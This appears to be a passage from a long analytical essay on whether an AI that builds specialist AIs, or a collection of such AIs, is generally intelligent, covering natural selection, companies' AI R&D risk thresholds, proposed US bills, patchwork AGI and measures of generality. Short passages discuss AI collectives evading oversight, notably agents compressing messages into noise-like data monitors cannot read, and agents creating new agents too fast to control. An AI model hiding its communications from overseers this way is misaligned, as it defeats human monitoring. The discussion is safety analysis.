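Some of the practical complaints don't apply to the designer. Rereading a mass of code costs money every time, but the designer trains the Go program once, for a day, and each move after that costs little. A model may misuse the facts it gets from search, whereas the Go program has the whole skill and plays reliably. If the user only wants good Go moves, there isn't much of an illusion.

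The charge is more serious for problems that nobody could prepare for. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a test of reasoning, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and hears only whether each choice was right. The tester then changes the rule without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of adaptation, but most adults adapt within minutes. An AI designer that takes a day to build a card sorter will finish long after the test is over. It could keep a card sorter ready, but the test is meant to measure how well someone handles an unfamiliar problem, and the tester can bring a different one next time.

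Tasks that combine abilities are also a problem. Following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory together. A designer with one product that transcribed speech and another that described pictures could miss a joke that depends on a cheerful voice and a miserable face. It could build a product for watching films, but it would have the same problem with the next combination that none of its products covered.

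The designer could still build one fast product with all ten abilities and give it every test. The product would be an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It would be natural to say that the designer had made an AGI, but the designer's own ten scores would not change.

The paper's treatment of memory complicates the charge about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights based on experience, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a trained network. If an added module can give a model memory, another could presumably give it skill at Go, and the designer could train such a module and attach it to itself. The charge would then apply only to products that remain separate from the designer, and what counts as separate depends on what it means to have an ability.

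### Natural selection as a designer

Natural selection is the strongest counterexample to the principle that whatever makes minds must itself be a mind, which people sometimes use to argue that the designer must be generally intelligent. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variations, and organisms with useful variations leave more offspring. Over billions of years this produced brains that can prove theorems and play Go, though nothing in the process pictured a brain in advance or compared plans for building one. In Chalmers's notation, natural selection has a G(x) of zero and a G′(x) at least as high as a human being's.

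In the 2019 paper *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, which would search automatically for a generally intelligent system. He contrasted this with the manual route, in which researchers discover the parts of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. The algorithm would have to search over network architectures and learning algorithms. It would also have to generate environments for AI systems to learn in, because a system that trains on one fixed task is unlikely to become general.

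Clune treats evolution on Earth as evidence that the second route can work. He distinguishes the process that generates AIs from the AI it should eventually produce. The process could be a crude loop that varies designs, tests them and uses a great deal of computation, while the resulting AI learned new things quickly. If it worked, researchers would presumably say that the algorithm had produced a general intelligence. That would not be a reason to call the algorithm itself intelligent, just as AlphaZero's skill at Go is not a reason to call its training method a Go champion.

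A possible reply is that natural selection is slow and doesn't respond to requests, so it may be a poor guide to an AI that designs AIs on request. One way to test this reply is to imagine natural selection being fast, or responding to requests, and see whether it would then seem intelligent.

If an enormous computer ran the same variation and selection in an afternoon and produced a human-level mind, only the speed of the process would have changed. Some definitions measure intelligence by how fast a system adapts, and under those the faster version would count as somewhat more intelligent. Under most other definitions, it is hard to see how a process with no intelligence could gain any by running faster.

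Designing things on request doesn't seem to make a system generally intelligent either. Animal breeders have directed selection for thousands of years by choosing which animals reproduce, and programmers do much the same when they write a rule for scoring candidate designs. The breeder or programmer supplies the goal, but the variation is still blind. A designer limited to search can also tune a Go network on request, and few people would call it a mind.

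A harder case is a blind process that returns an excellent AI for any request within a day. It would do everything the Go designer does, so anyone who judges intelligence only by results would have to treat the two alike. Someone who denied that the blind process is intelligent could no longer point to delay or an inability to respond to requests, and would have to say that intelligence requires some internal understanding.

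A blind process may not be that fast. Suppose a design involves 30 choices with ten options each. There are 10³⁰ possible designs, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years to test them all. If each choice could be improved separately, 300 tests would be enough. Evolution works because living things are somewhere between these extremes, which lets partial improvements survive and accumulate. AI design is probably in between as well, but a single test may mean training a network for hours, so a designer with only a day has to know roughly which designs are worth trying.

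The reply about time and requests therefore gives a good reason to expect a fast designer to understand a lot about its tasks, which is a factual claim. It doesn't support the principle that making a mind is enough for being one.

Natural selection is a counterexample to the slogan about minds making minds, but Drexler's five steps don't depend on that slogan. His argument is about CAIS, which has to deliver the services it develops to whoever asks for them, and natural selection doesn't do that.

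### Where AI companies draw the line

To decide when an AI's skill at AI research calls for special precautions, large AI developers track AI R&D as a capability in its own right rather than waiting for AGI. Their main published rules are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

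| Company | Level | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause |
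| Google | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Anthropic's doubling is demanding because it means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing. Two such years in one would be worth an 81-fold increase. Anthropic notes that making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

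OpenAI's example of its Critical level is achieving, in four weeks, an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3. The company says that at that level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI believed it had already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

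None of the five levels requires the AI to do anything except AI research, so a system that couldn't follow a film could still meet one of them and trigger the precautions. Anthropic's policy names energy, robotics and weapons development as other fields where automated research could be dangerous, but for now the company tests only AI R&D, partly because it is easier to assess. If skill at AI R&D guaranteed skill in the other fields, there would be less need to list them. But Anthropic also warns that automating AI R&D alone could bring on the dangers in all the other fields very quickly.

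This supports the specialist view only a little. Companies set their levels according to danger, so they would want to track automated AI research whether or not it required general intelligence. An AI that could replace every researcher at Anthropic might also be general in practice. Google's framework also makes it less clear which system has the skill, because Google expects faster progress to come more from several models working together within its procedures than from any one model.

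Without a criterion from OpenAI, one person could take its phrase "superhuman research-scientist" to mean a specialist and another a general intelligence. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that if the phrase means something different in kind from the narrow superhuman performance that AI already shows, OpenAI should explain the difference. The essay also points out that outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement, so whether a model fits the phrase depends on OpenAI's own reading of it.

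### Where proposed laws draw it

Members of the US Congress have proposed two lines, one based on breadth and the other on self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill based on breadth in September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence mainly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An AI that could overthrow the government or otherwise disempower humanity would also count, however narrow it was.

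The Go designer lacks the required breadth, but the bill's definition extends to any AI that people could "easily" modify to have it. Connecting the designer to a hundred of its products might be an easy modification. If a court agreed, the designer would count as superintelligent because of abilities it could acquire. That reading would be close to Drexler's view, even though the bill would ban the system.

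The bill would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. The third trait comes closest to AI design, but the Go designer might not have it, because it builds separate programs and doesn't change its own network. A company might also avoid the ban by rearranging its programs without making them any less capable, since, as Drexler points out, self-modification in software is partly a matter of description. The traits could also be too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have them.

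Representative Ro Khanna proposed the other line, which ignores breadth, also in September. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls it a temporary ban on "recursive AI", almost the same term Hendrycks and colleagues use.

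A ban on self-improvement could apply to an AI that did only AI research, and might not apply to a broadly capable assistant that did none. The ban would be hard to apply to the Go designer. It wouldn't be improving itself as long as its customers wanted Go programs and label readers, but one of them could ask it for a better AI designer.

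## The view that the collection is general, not the designer

After a year of requests, the Go designer might have built ten thousand products. If a program passed each new task to the right product, a user could get almost anything done. On this view, the whole collection is generally intelligent, although the Go program, the X-ray reader and the designer that built them are not. The collection is general because of everything its members can do together, including developing new members. In Drexler's version, a pool of services is general because it can develop further services.

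On this view, nothing is general on the designer's first day, because it has built nothing and there is no collection yet. A year later the collection is general, though the designer may not have changed. Someone persuaded by Drexler's argument would call the designer general from the start. Someone who considers it a specialist throughout could still accept that the collection had become general.

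### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a group of agents with complementary skills may reach AGI before any single agent does. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their main concern is safety. Most methods for testing and correcting AI deal with one model at a time, so a developer could test every member of a group, find nothing alarming, and still miss what the group could do.

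An agent that can't do a task well looks for another agent with more skill or better tools and delegates the task to it. If no agent can do the whole task, they can split it up, reframe it or work on it together. For this to work between companies, agents need a common way to find each other and exchange messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent are two existing standards for connecting agents and tools.

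Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four AI agents producing a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B, which can search the web, for market news and a company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and news to analyse trends. Agent A then writes a summary. The group can do financial analysis, though none of the agents can do it alone.

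The agents in this example differ mostly in their tools. A current language model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could write the report by itself. So the example shows a group doing something that none of its members can do, but that a single model could. In *From AGI to ASI*, another report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial in much this way. Developers give copies of one general model different instructions, and the gains often come from having many copies work at once. This makes the work faster, but it doesn't combine narrow systems into a general one.

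There are reasons to expect more specialisation. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Developers also surround models with scaffolding, code that guides them through a certain kind of work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that scaffolding for one field can make an agent worse at others.

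Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a mathematical argument. Suppose a single model learns from N examples that vary in D dimensions. Its error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), so learning is very slow when D is large. Now suppose the examples really come from K separate tasks, each of which varies in only d dimensions, and a specialist learns each one. Leaving out constants, the two errors are:

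single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

With a million examples, ten dimensions overall and five tasks of two dimensions each, the single model's error is about 0.25 and the specialists' is 0.005. This comparison favors the specialists because it assumes that every task reaches the right specialist, which is a hard problem in itself, and that the single model never learns how the tasks divide. Large networks seem to learn much of this sort of structure, since one language model can translate novels and write code.

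The hypothesis also predicts that a patchwork of systems will become general before any single model does. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have since gone well past that limit, and the more a single model can do, the less likely it is that a patchwork will be first. But a patchwork could still be general even if a single model becomes general first.

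It might be hard to tell when a collection of AIs had become general. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. What counts as enough depends on which tasks matter, and people disagree about that. The test is also harder to apply to groups that include people, because each person is already generally intelligent. If a collection hires people for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as general in a weaker sense, provided its AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

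### Minds and firms

The idea that parts without intelligence can add up to a mind is much older. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made it the theme of *The Society of Mind*. In the *Prologue*, he says he will explain how a mind can be made of many small parts that are "each mindless by itself". Minsky called these parts agents, but they are far simpler than today's AI agents and closer to a few lines of a program.

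Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the theory to a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that copied towers of children's blocks. Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students had to write hundreds of small programs for it, with names like Move, See and Grasp. No method worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed information about the kinds of object it was likely to see.

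If Minsky was right, people are themselves collections of parts, none of which is generally intelligent. Having narrow parts would then not be enough reason to deny that a machine is general. The theory is far from established, though, and Singh notes that few researchers had tried to build much of it.

Minsky also thought that a mind could grow without gaining any new skill. The passage *Papert's Principle* (1988) discusses an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget in which someone pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. Young children say there is now more water. In Minsky's account, this is because an agent called Tall responds to the water's height and answers "more". Older children have the same eyesight and the same agents, but managers now control those agents. A manager called Appearance answers "more" if only Tall is active and "less" if only Thin is. If both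 are active, Appearance gives no answer, and a manager called History correctly answers that the amount is the same because no water was added or removed.

A patchwork could improve in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues think it might become AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduced a program that was much better at distributing tasks among existing agents. The sudden change would not require an AI designer to build any new agents.

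Firms are the more familiar comparison. No one person at an aircraft manufacturer can design the wing, negotiate the loans and train the pilots, but the company does all three. Philosophers call such a body a group agent when it can hold views and pursue aims that differ from its members' own. Genewein and colleagues think AI firms could have an advantage over human ones, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker directly and would need fewer layers of managers. They also say a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem.

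Singh points out a weakness in Minsky's metaphor of a society, which is that people, unlike Minsky's agents, are general-purpose. The comparison with a firm has the same weakness. When a customer asks for something unusual, an employee can read about it, phone a friend and improvise. Much of a firm's flexibility probably comes from employees like this. Firms therefore show that a group can do more than any member, but they are weak evidence about whether narrow members can add up to something general. The brain is better evidence for that, if Minsky described it correctly.

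*The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post by Gharbawi on a Bank of England staff blog, adds the example of ant colonies. They build and navigate with no one in charge because each ant responds to chemical trails that others leave. An ant colony isn't generally intelligent, and Gharbawi doesn't claim that it is, but it does show that a collection may not need a manager.

### How a collective differs from a single system

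In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo, who doubted that Drexler's services would combine well, discusses groups in which each member is generally intelligent by itself. For example, a company might train one AGI and run many copies of it that share what they learn. Ngo distinguishes these groups from Drexler's services and from the parts of a single network that developers train as a whole. A patchwork of specialists is closer to Drexler's services, but some of Ngo's comparisons still apply to it.

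A collective might be easier to understand than a single network, whose parts can develop private ways of communicating. Members of a collective have to send each other messages in a shared language, which people could read. Ngo suggests limiting how much data members can exchange, to keep their messages closer to human speech. A commenter replied that this could backfire, because AIs with little room for their messages would compress them, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the method. The risk is probably smaller when the agents come from many companies, since agents built separately have to be able to read each other's messages.

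A collective is harder to train than a single system. Developers can retrain a single system on a new objective, but when a group does badly, it may be unclear which member to correct. A wrong profit figure in the financial report could be the fault of the agent that found the filing, the one that read it or the one that did the sums. Another problem, according to Ngo, is that an agent starting to learn a new skill may get in the others' way at first, so the whole group's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying.

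Changing how the members of a collective work together is easier than redesigning the inside of a mind, and the collective could even make such changes itself. But a collective is less efficient than a single mind, because parts that train together fit together better. Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice the usual size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating.

Ngo expects a collective to be less single-minded than an equally intelligent single AGI, because its members may have different goals. But competition among them could push the group toward dangerous behaviour that no member intended. Ngo compares this to competition between companies, which makes humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees. There is less reason to expect a patchwork of narrow agents to include one with sweeping goals, but competition could make the patchwork dangerous in the same way.

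The same commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and suggested a test in which you cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both sides still behave as if they were pursuing something. The Go designer and its Go program would count as two systems, because each could carry on with its own job. They could also form one larger system, and when a tool counts as part of its user is a separate dispute.

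### The designer as the part that fills gaps

On the collective view, the AI designer supplies abilities that the other members of the collection lack. The collection needs the designer more when its tasks change often.

Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that a collection of fixed specialists, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", would count as generally intelligent. He is answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that intelligence means doing more with less, as physicists do when they use one inverse square law for gravity, light and sound. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". Kilov replies that most human expertise looks more like the calculators. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the stronger players had more trouble adapting than the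 weaker ones. Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. If we call these people intelligent, Kilov argues, we should say the same of a system made of millions of equally brittle modules.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human experts reason from a few deep principles. It is a weaker defence of a fixed collection, because the experiments measure how well experts cope soon after a change. The accountant can study the new law and will presumably master it before long, whereas a tax program that nobody updates will keep applying the old one. The ability to learn, which a fixed collection lacks, may be a large part of why we call the accountant intelligent.

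When the tax law changes, the collection sends the AI designer a request, and a day later it has a member that knows the new law. A collection without a designer could meet the definitions in the "do" column, but to meet those in the "learn" column it would need the designer or some other member that learns. So the collection can be general without the designer only while its tasks stay familiar. Quite a lot of tasks count as familiar, because the members can combine old skills in new ways, as the four agents did for the financial report.

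Someone or something also has to notice the gap. If the tax program confidently applies the old law and no other member checks its work, the designer never gets a request. The designer can repair only the weaknesses the collection detects, so a collection that is bad at checking its own work may stay narrow in ways its users notice before it does.

Tomašev and colleagues treat the creation of agents by other agents mainly as a danger. They propose supervised markets in which AI agents trade services. An agent that produced new agents too quickly could have its computing power automatically limited or be cut off from the rest. They worry that a network that improves its own members and structure could move rapidly from AGI to superintelligence. An agent that keeps a collection general by designing new members when tasks change could therefore also make the collection much harder to control.

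### When added breadth hides a fatal gap

A collection of services can look broad because it has many excellent members and still lack something essential, such as a memory. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes the same objection to the equal weights that Hendrycks and colleagues use, under which an AI could earn nine points toward AGI for speed alone even if it stored no new memories.

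Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean. If a system has scores s₁ to sₙ on n abilities, the formula is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score.

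Suppose two collections have the following scores out of 100:

| | Reading | Mathematics | Vision | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even collection | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Collection with a gap | 66 | 66 | 66 | 2 | 50 | 27.5 | 7.3 |

Both collections have the same arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the second is the fourth root of 66 × 66 × 66 × 2, or about 27.5. If an AI designer adds 18 points to reading, the geometric mean rises only to about 29, but if it adds them to memory, the geometric mean rises to about 49. The arithmetic mean is 54.5 either way. On Fourati's kind of measure, then, improving weak abilities raises the score far more than improving strong ones.

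No single value of p is obviously correct, so Fourati averages the results from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. Both models scored zero for storing memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16, but a replacement ten times smaller would have lowered it by about a fifth. The exact figures therefore mean little, though the large drop shows how uneven the models were. Fourati also says that no single number can capture general intelligence, and that any such score depends on the tests included.

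A defender of the collective view can accept nearly all of this. The measure penalises missing abilities, and the score is the same whether a system's abilities are in one network or fifty. Ten specialists with only one ability each would individually have a geometric mean of zero, but together they could have no zeros, as long as each task reached the right specialist. The defender can add that a collection with an AI designer can build a specialist it lacks, just as a firm without a lawyer can hire one. A gap that can be filled within a day matters little unless the task can't wait.

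This answers the objection that parts are missing, but the parts may still work badly together. Despite its name, the coherence-based measure measures how balanced the abilities are. Suppose ten services each had a perfect score for a different ability but couldn't exchange messages. If we gave the collection its best member's score for each ability, it would get 100 for every value of p, but it couldn't produce the financial report. A defender of this view has to show that the collection can handle tasks that need several abilities at once, and only experiments on real teams of AIs can show how well it handles them.

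## The view that the question has no single answer

People who hold the first three views disagree about which system is generally intelligent, but they all assume that a system either is or isn't. Those who hold the fourth view reject that assumption. Some think that nothing is generally intelligent, including people. Others think that generality comes in degrees, and that the degree depends on which tasks someone chooses to count.

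### Human intelligence as specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, identify two claims behind the usual practice of treating people as the standard of generality. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a great many things, such as plan, walk and recognise objects. The other is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to chess. They consider both claims circular, because if "general" is defined by what people can do, people will automatically count as general.

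Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. Carlsen shows how far a person can adapt to chess, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world. That is why walking across a crowded room feels easy to people and chess feels hard, even though chess has been much easier to automate.

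The example also makes people look rather like the Go designer, because they are bad at chess by this standard but wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues count only how well people play. Someone who also counted the programs would rate human generality higher from the same facts.

One paper rejects existing definitions of AGI. It argues that Legg and Hutter's is impossible to meet, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. It also argues that the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues isn't really general, because it covers only human abilities, and that OpenAI's is impossible to assess, because the list of valuable work keeps growing. The paper proposes replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is the ability to learn any human task to a superhuman level, as well as useful tasks that people can't do. SAI is measured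 by speed of learning.

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge progress by how quickly and reliably a system can "produce new competence", a phrase that seems to cover competence in a separate program. The Go designer would score very well on this measure, since it needs a day where people need years. They also recommend building the strongest possible specialists and connecting them where necessary, which is roughly what the designer's customers would end up with. One of their reasons is negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters.

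They would still refuse to call the designer general, because it would do tasks well by making specialists, and even a large number of useful tasks would be a tiny part of all possible tasks. Their definition is close to Chollet's, but one of their main objections to his is that he uses the word "general". They think the word is harmful because researchers who believe that people are general will try to copy people. They may be right, but a customer would learn nothing from the refusal about what the designer can do.

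Measuring a designer's speed also requires deciding which tasks are useful enough to include and how to combine their times. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of usefulness to others. The method of combining times can change which designer ranks as faster. Suppose one designer needs 1 day for Go and 30 days for translating contracts, and another needs 10 days for each. The second is faster by the arithmetic mean, at 10 days against 15.5, but the first is faster by the geometric mean, at about 5.5 days against 10.

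### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had made the same case more bluntly in December 2025, saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, by Legg and Hutter's standard, is success in every computable environment. Hassabis requires only that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time and memory. He thinks brains and today's foundation models both roughly qualify, because they approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns.

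They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they can't remember enough positions to explore the possible moves thoroughly. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and his co-authors answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people think their own intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

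People can learn only a small sliver of all possible tasks. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², ways to fill the board. A rule that sorted these arrangements into two groups at random would need a table with 10¹⁷² entries. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no brain or computer could learn such a rule. But the rules that matter to people have patterns and take far less space to state. So LeCun can be right that people can learn almost none of the possible tasks, even if Hassabis is right that they can learn an impressive share of the interesting ones.

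An AI designer can meet Hassabis's definition very easily. With unlimited time and memory, a crude program that tested every possible Go program would eventually find a superb one, but few people would call the crude program intelligent. Adding a time limit would make the definition stricter, but would also bring it close to Goldfeder and colleagues' measure.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the term "general intelligence" but deny that it can be measured on a single scale. They argue against the common picture in which AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments,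 and there is no correct way to list and weight them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, changing a picture in a way that people can't see can cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Critics have taken this as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments in which classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

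They conclude that neither a bizarre failure nor brilliance at one task shows whether a system has broad ability. So we can infer little about the Go designer's other abilities from its bad play. We can infer just as little from its talent for design, unless designing AI itself draws on many abilities. The day's delay wouldn't disqualify it either, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't require a system to succeed on its first try.

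Some systems can be compared without a single scale of generality. If one system can do everything that another can and more, it is more general however one weights the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. Systems with very different strengths, such as the Go designer and an ordinary adult, are harder to compare, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect most comparisons between AI and people to be of this kind.

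### Whether AI test scores share a common factor

A single scale would be more defensible if abilities rose and fell together, because one number would then capture most of the differences between systems. Human abilities do rise and fall together to a considerable extent, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor in language models.

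Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 tests. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis uses 19 models that had scores on all five of a core set: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The method, principal component analysis, first rescales the tests so that scores on each are equally spread out. It then finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, then the combination that captures most of what is left, and so on. If λ₁ to λ₅ are the variances of these combinations, the first one's share of the total is:

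ρ₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ + λ₅)

With five tests, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix sum to 5, and ρ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, as a share of that total. ρ₁ would be near 20% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. Krakauer found that λ₁ was 4.50, which makes ρ₁ 90%.

Part of this comes from newer models beating older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over release dates, the share fell to 77%, still well above the human figure. Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%. The common factor is therefore well supported, at least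 for language models on standard tests.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The factor accounted for about 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer thinks the drop reflects real specialisation, as companies began to use different architectures and train models specifically for code. But with only seven models in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A later figure of 64%, on four tests, comes from four models.

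Krakauer also removed the common factor, found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, and took this as evidence of trade-offs, such as between knowledge and programming. Much of the negative correlation comes from removing the factor. All five tests contribute almost equally to it, so once it is subtracted, a model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and if some are high, others must be low. This makes the average correlation around −0.25 for any set of models, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pattern of correlations is more informative than the average. Competition mathematics went with science, and school arithmetic went with programming.

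Even a perfect common factor wouldn't show that any model was general, because it describes how models differ from one another. The factor could be just as strong if every model were bad at all five tests but some were slightly less bad. The result also depends on the tests. DeepSeek-R1, which was strong at mathematics and weak at Go, would look much more uneven on a set of tests that included Go. The common factor gives some reason to expect that a language model good at AI research will also do well on other written tests, but no reason to expect the same of a designer that works in some other way.

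### Levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate generality on five levels, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing, instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. They rate it separately from an agent's autonomy, its power to affect the world and the complexity of its goals. Their example systems are now old.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
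|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, but not even closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work in most domains of human mental tasks | None given |
| G.5 | Do all human mental tasks in every domain | None given |

By itself, the Go designer would be at G.1 or G.2, depending on whether designing AIs is one task or a family of tasks. If it were connected to enough of the AIs it has designed, it could be at G.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an agent's ratings can change when developers give it new tools or deploy it differently. The two ratings therefore need not conflict, since they would apply to different arrangements of the same programs.

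The levels form a single scale, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to them too. A system that masters mathematics but none of five other domains covers one domain out of six. If someone divides mathematics into ten branches, the same system covers ten out of fifteen, a majority. The levels may still be good enough for their purpose, which is to help regulators decide whether rules should cover one industry or many.

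### The case that current models are already general

A term with no exact boundary can still have clear cases. People are clearly generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator clearly is not, although its arithmetic is superhuman. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that current language models are also a clear case of general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasoning that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries".

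In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had earlier made a similar point by comparing the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far weaker than later machines, but it was already general-purpose because people could program it for many kinds of work. By this comparison, an AI system can be general long before it performs well.

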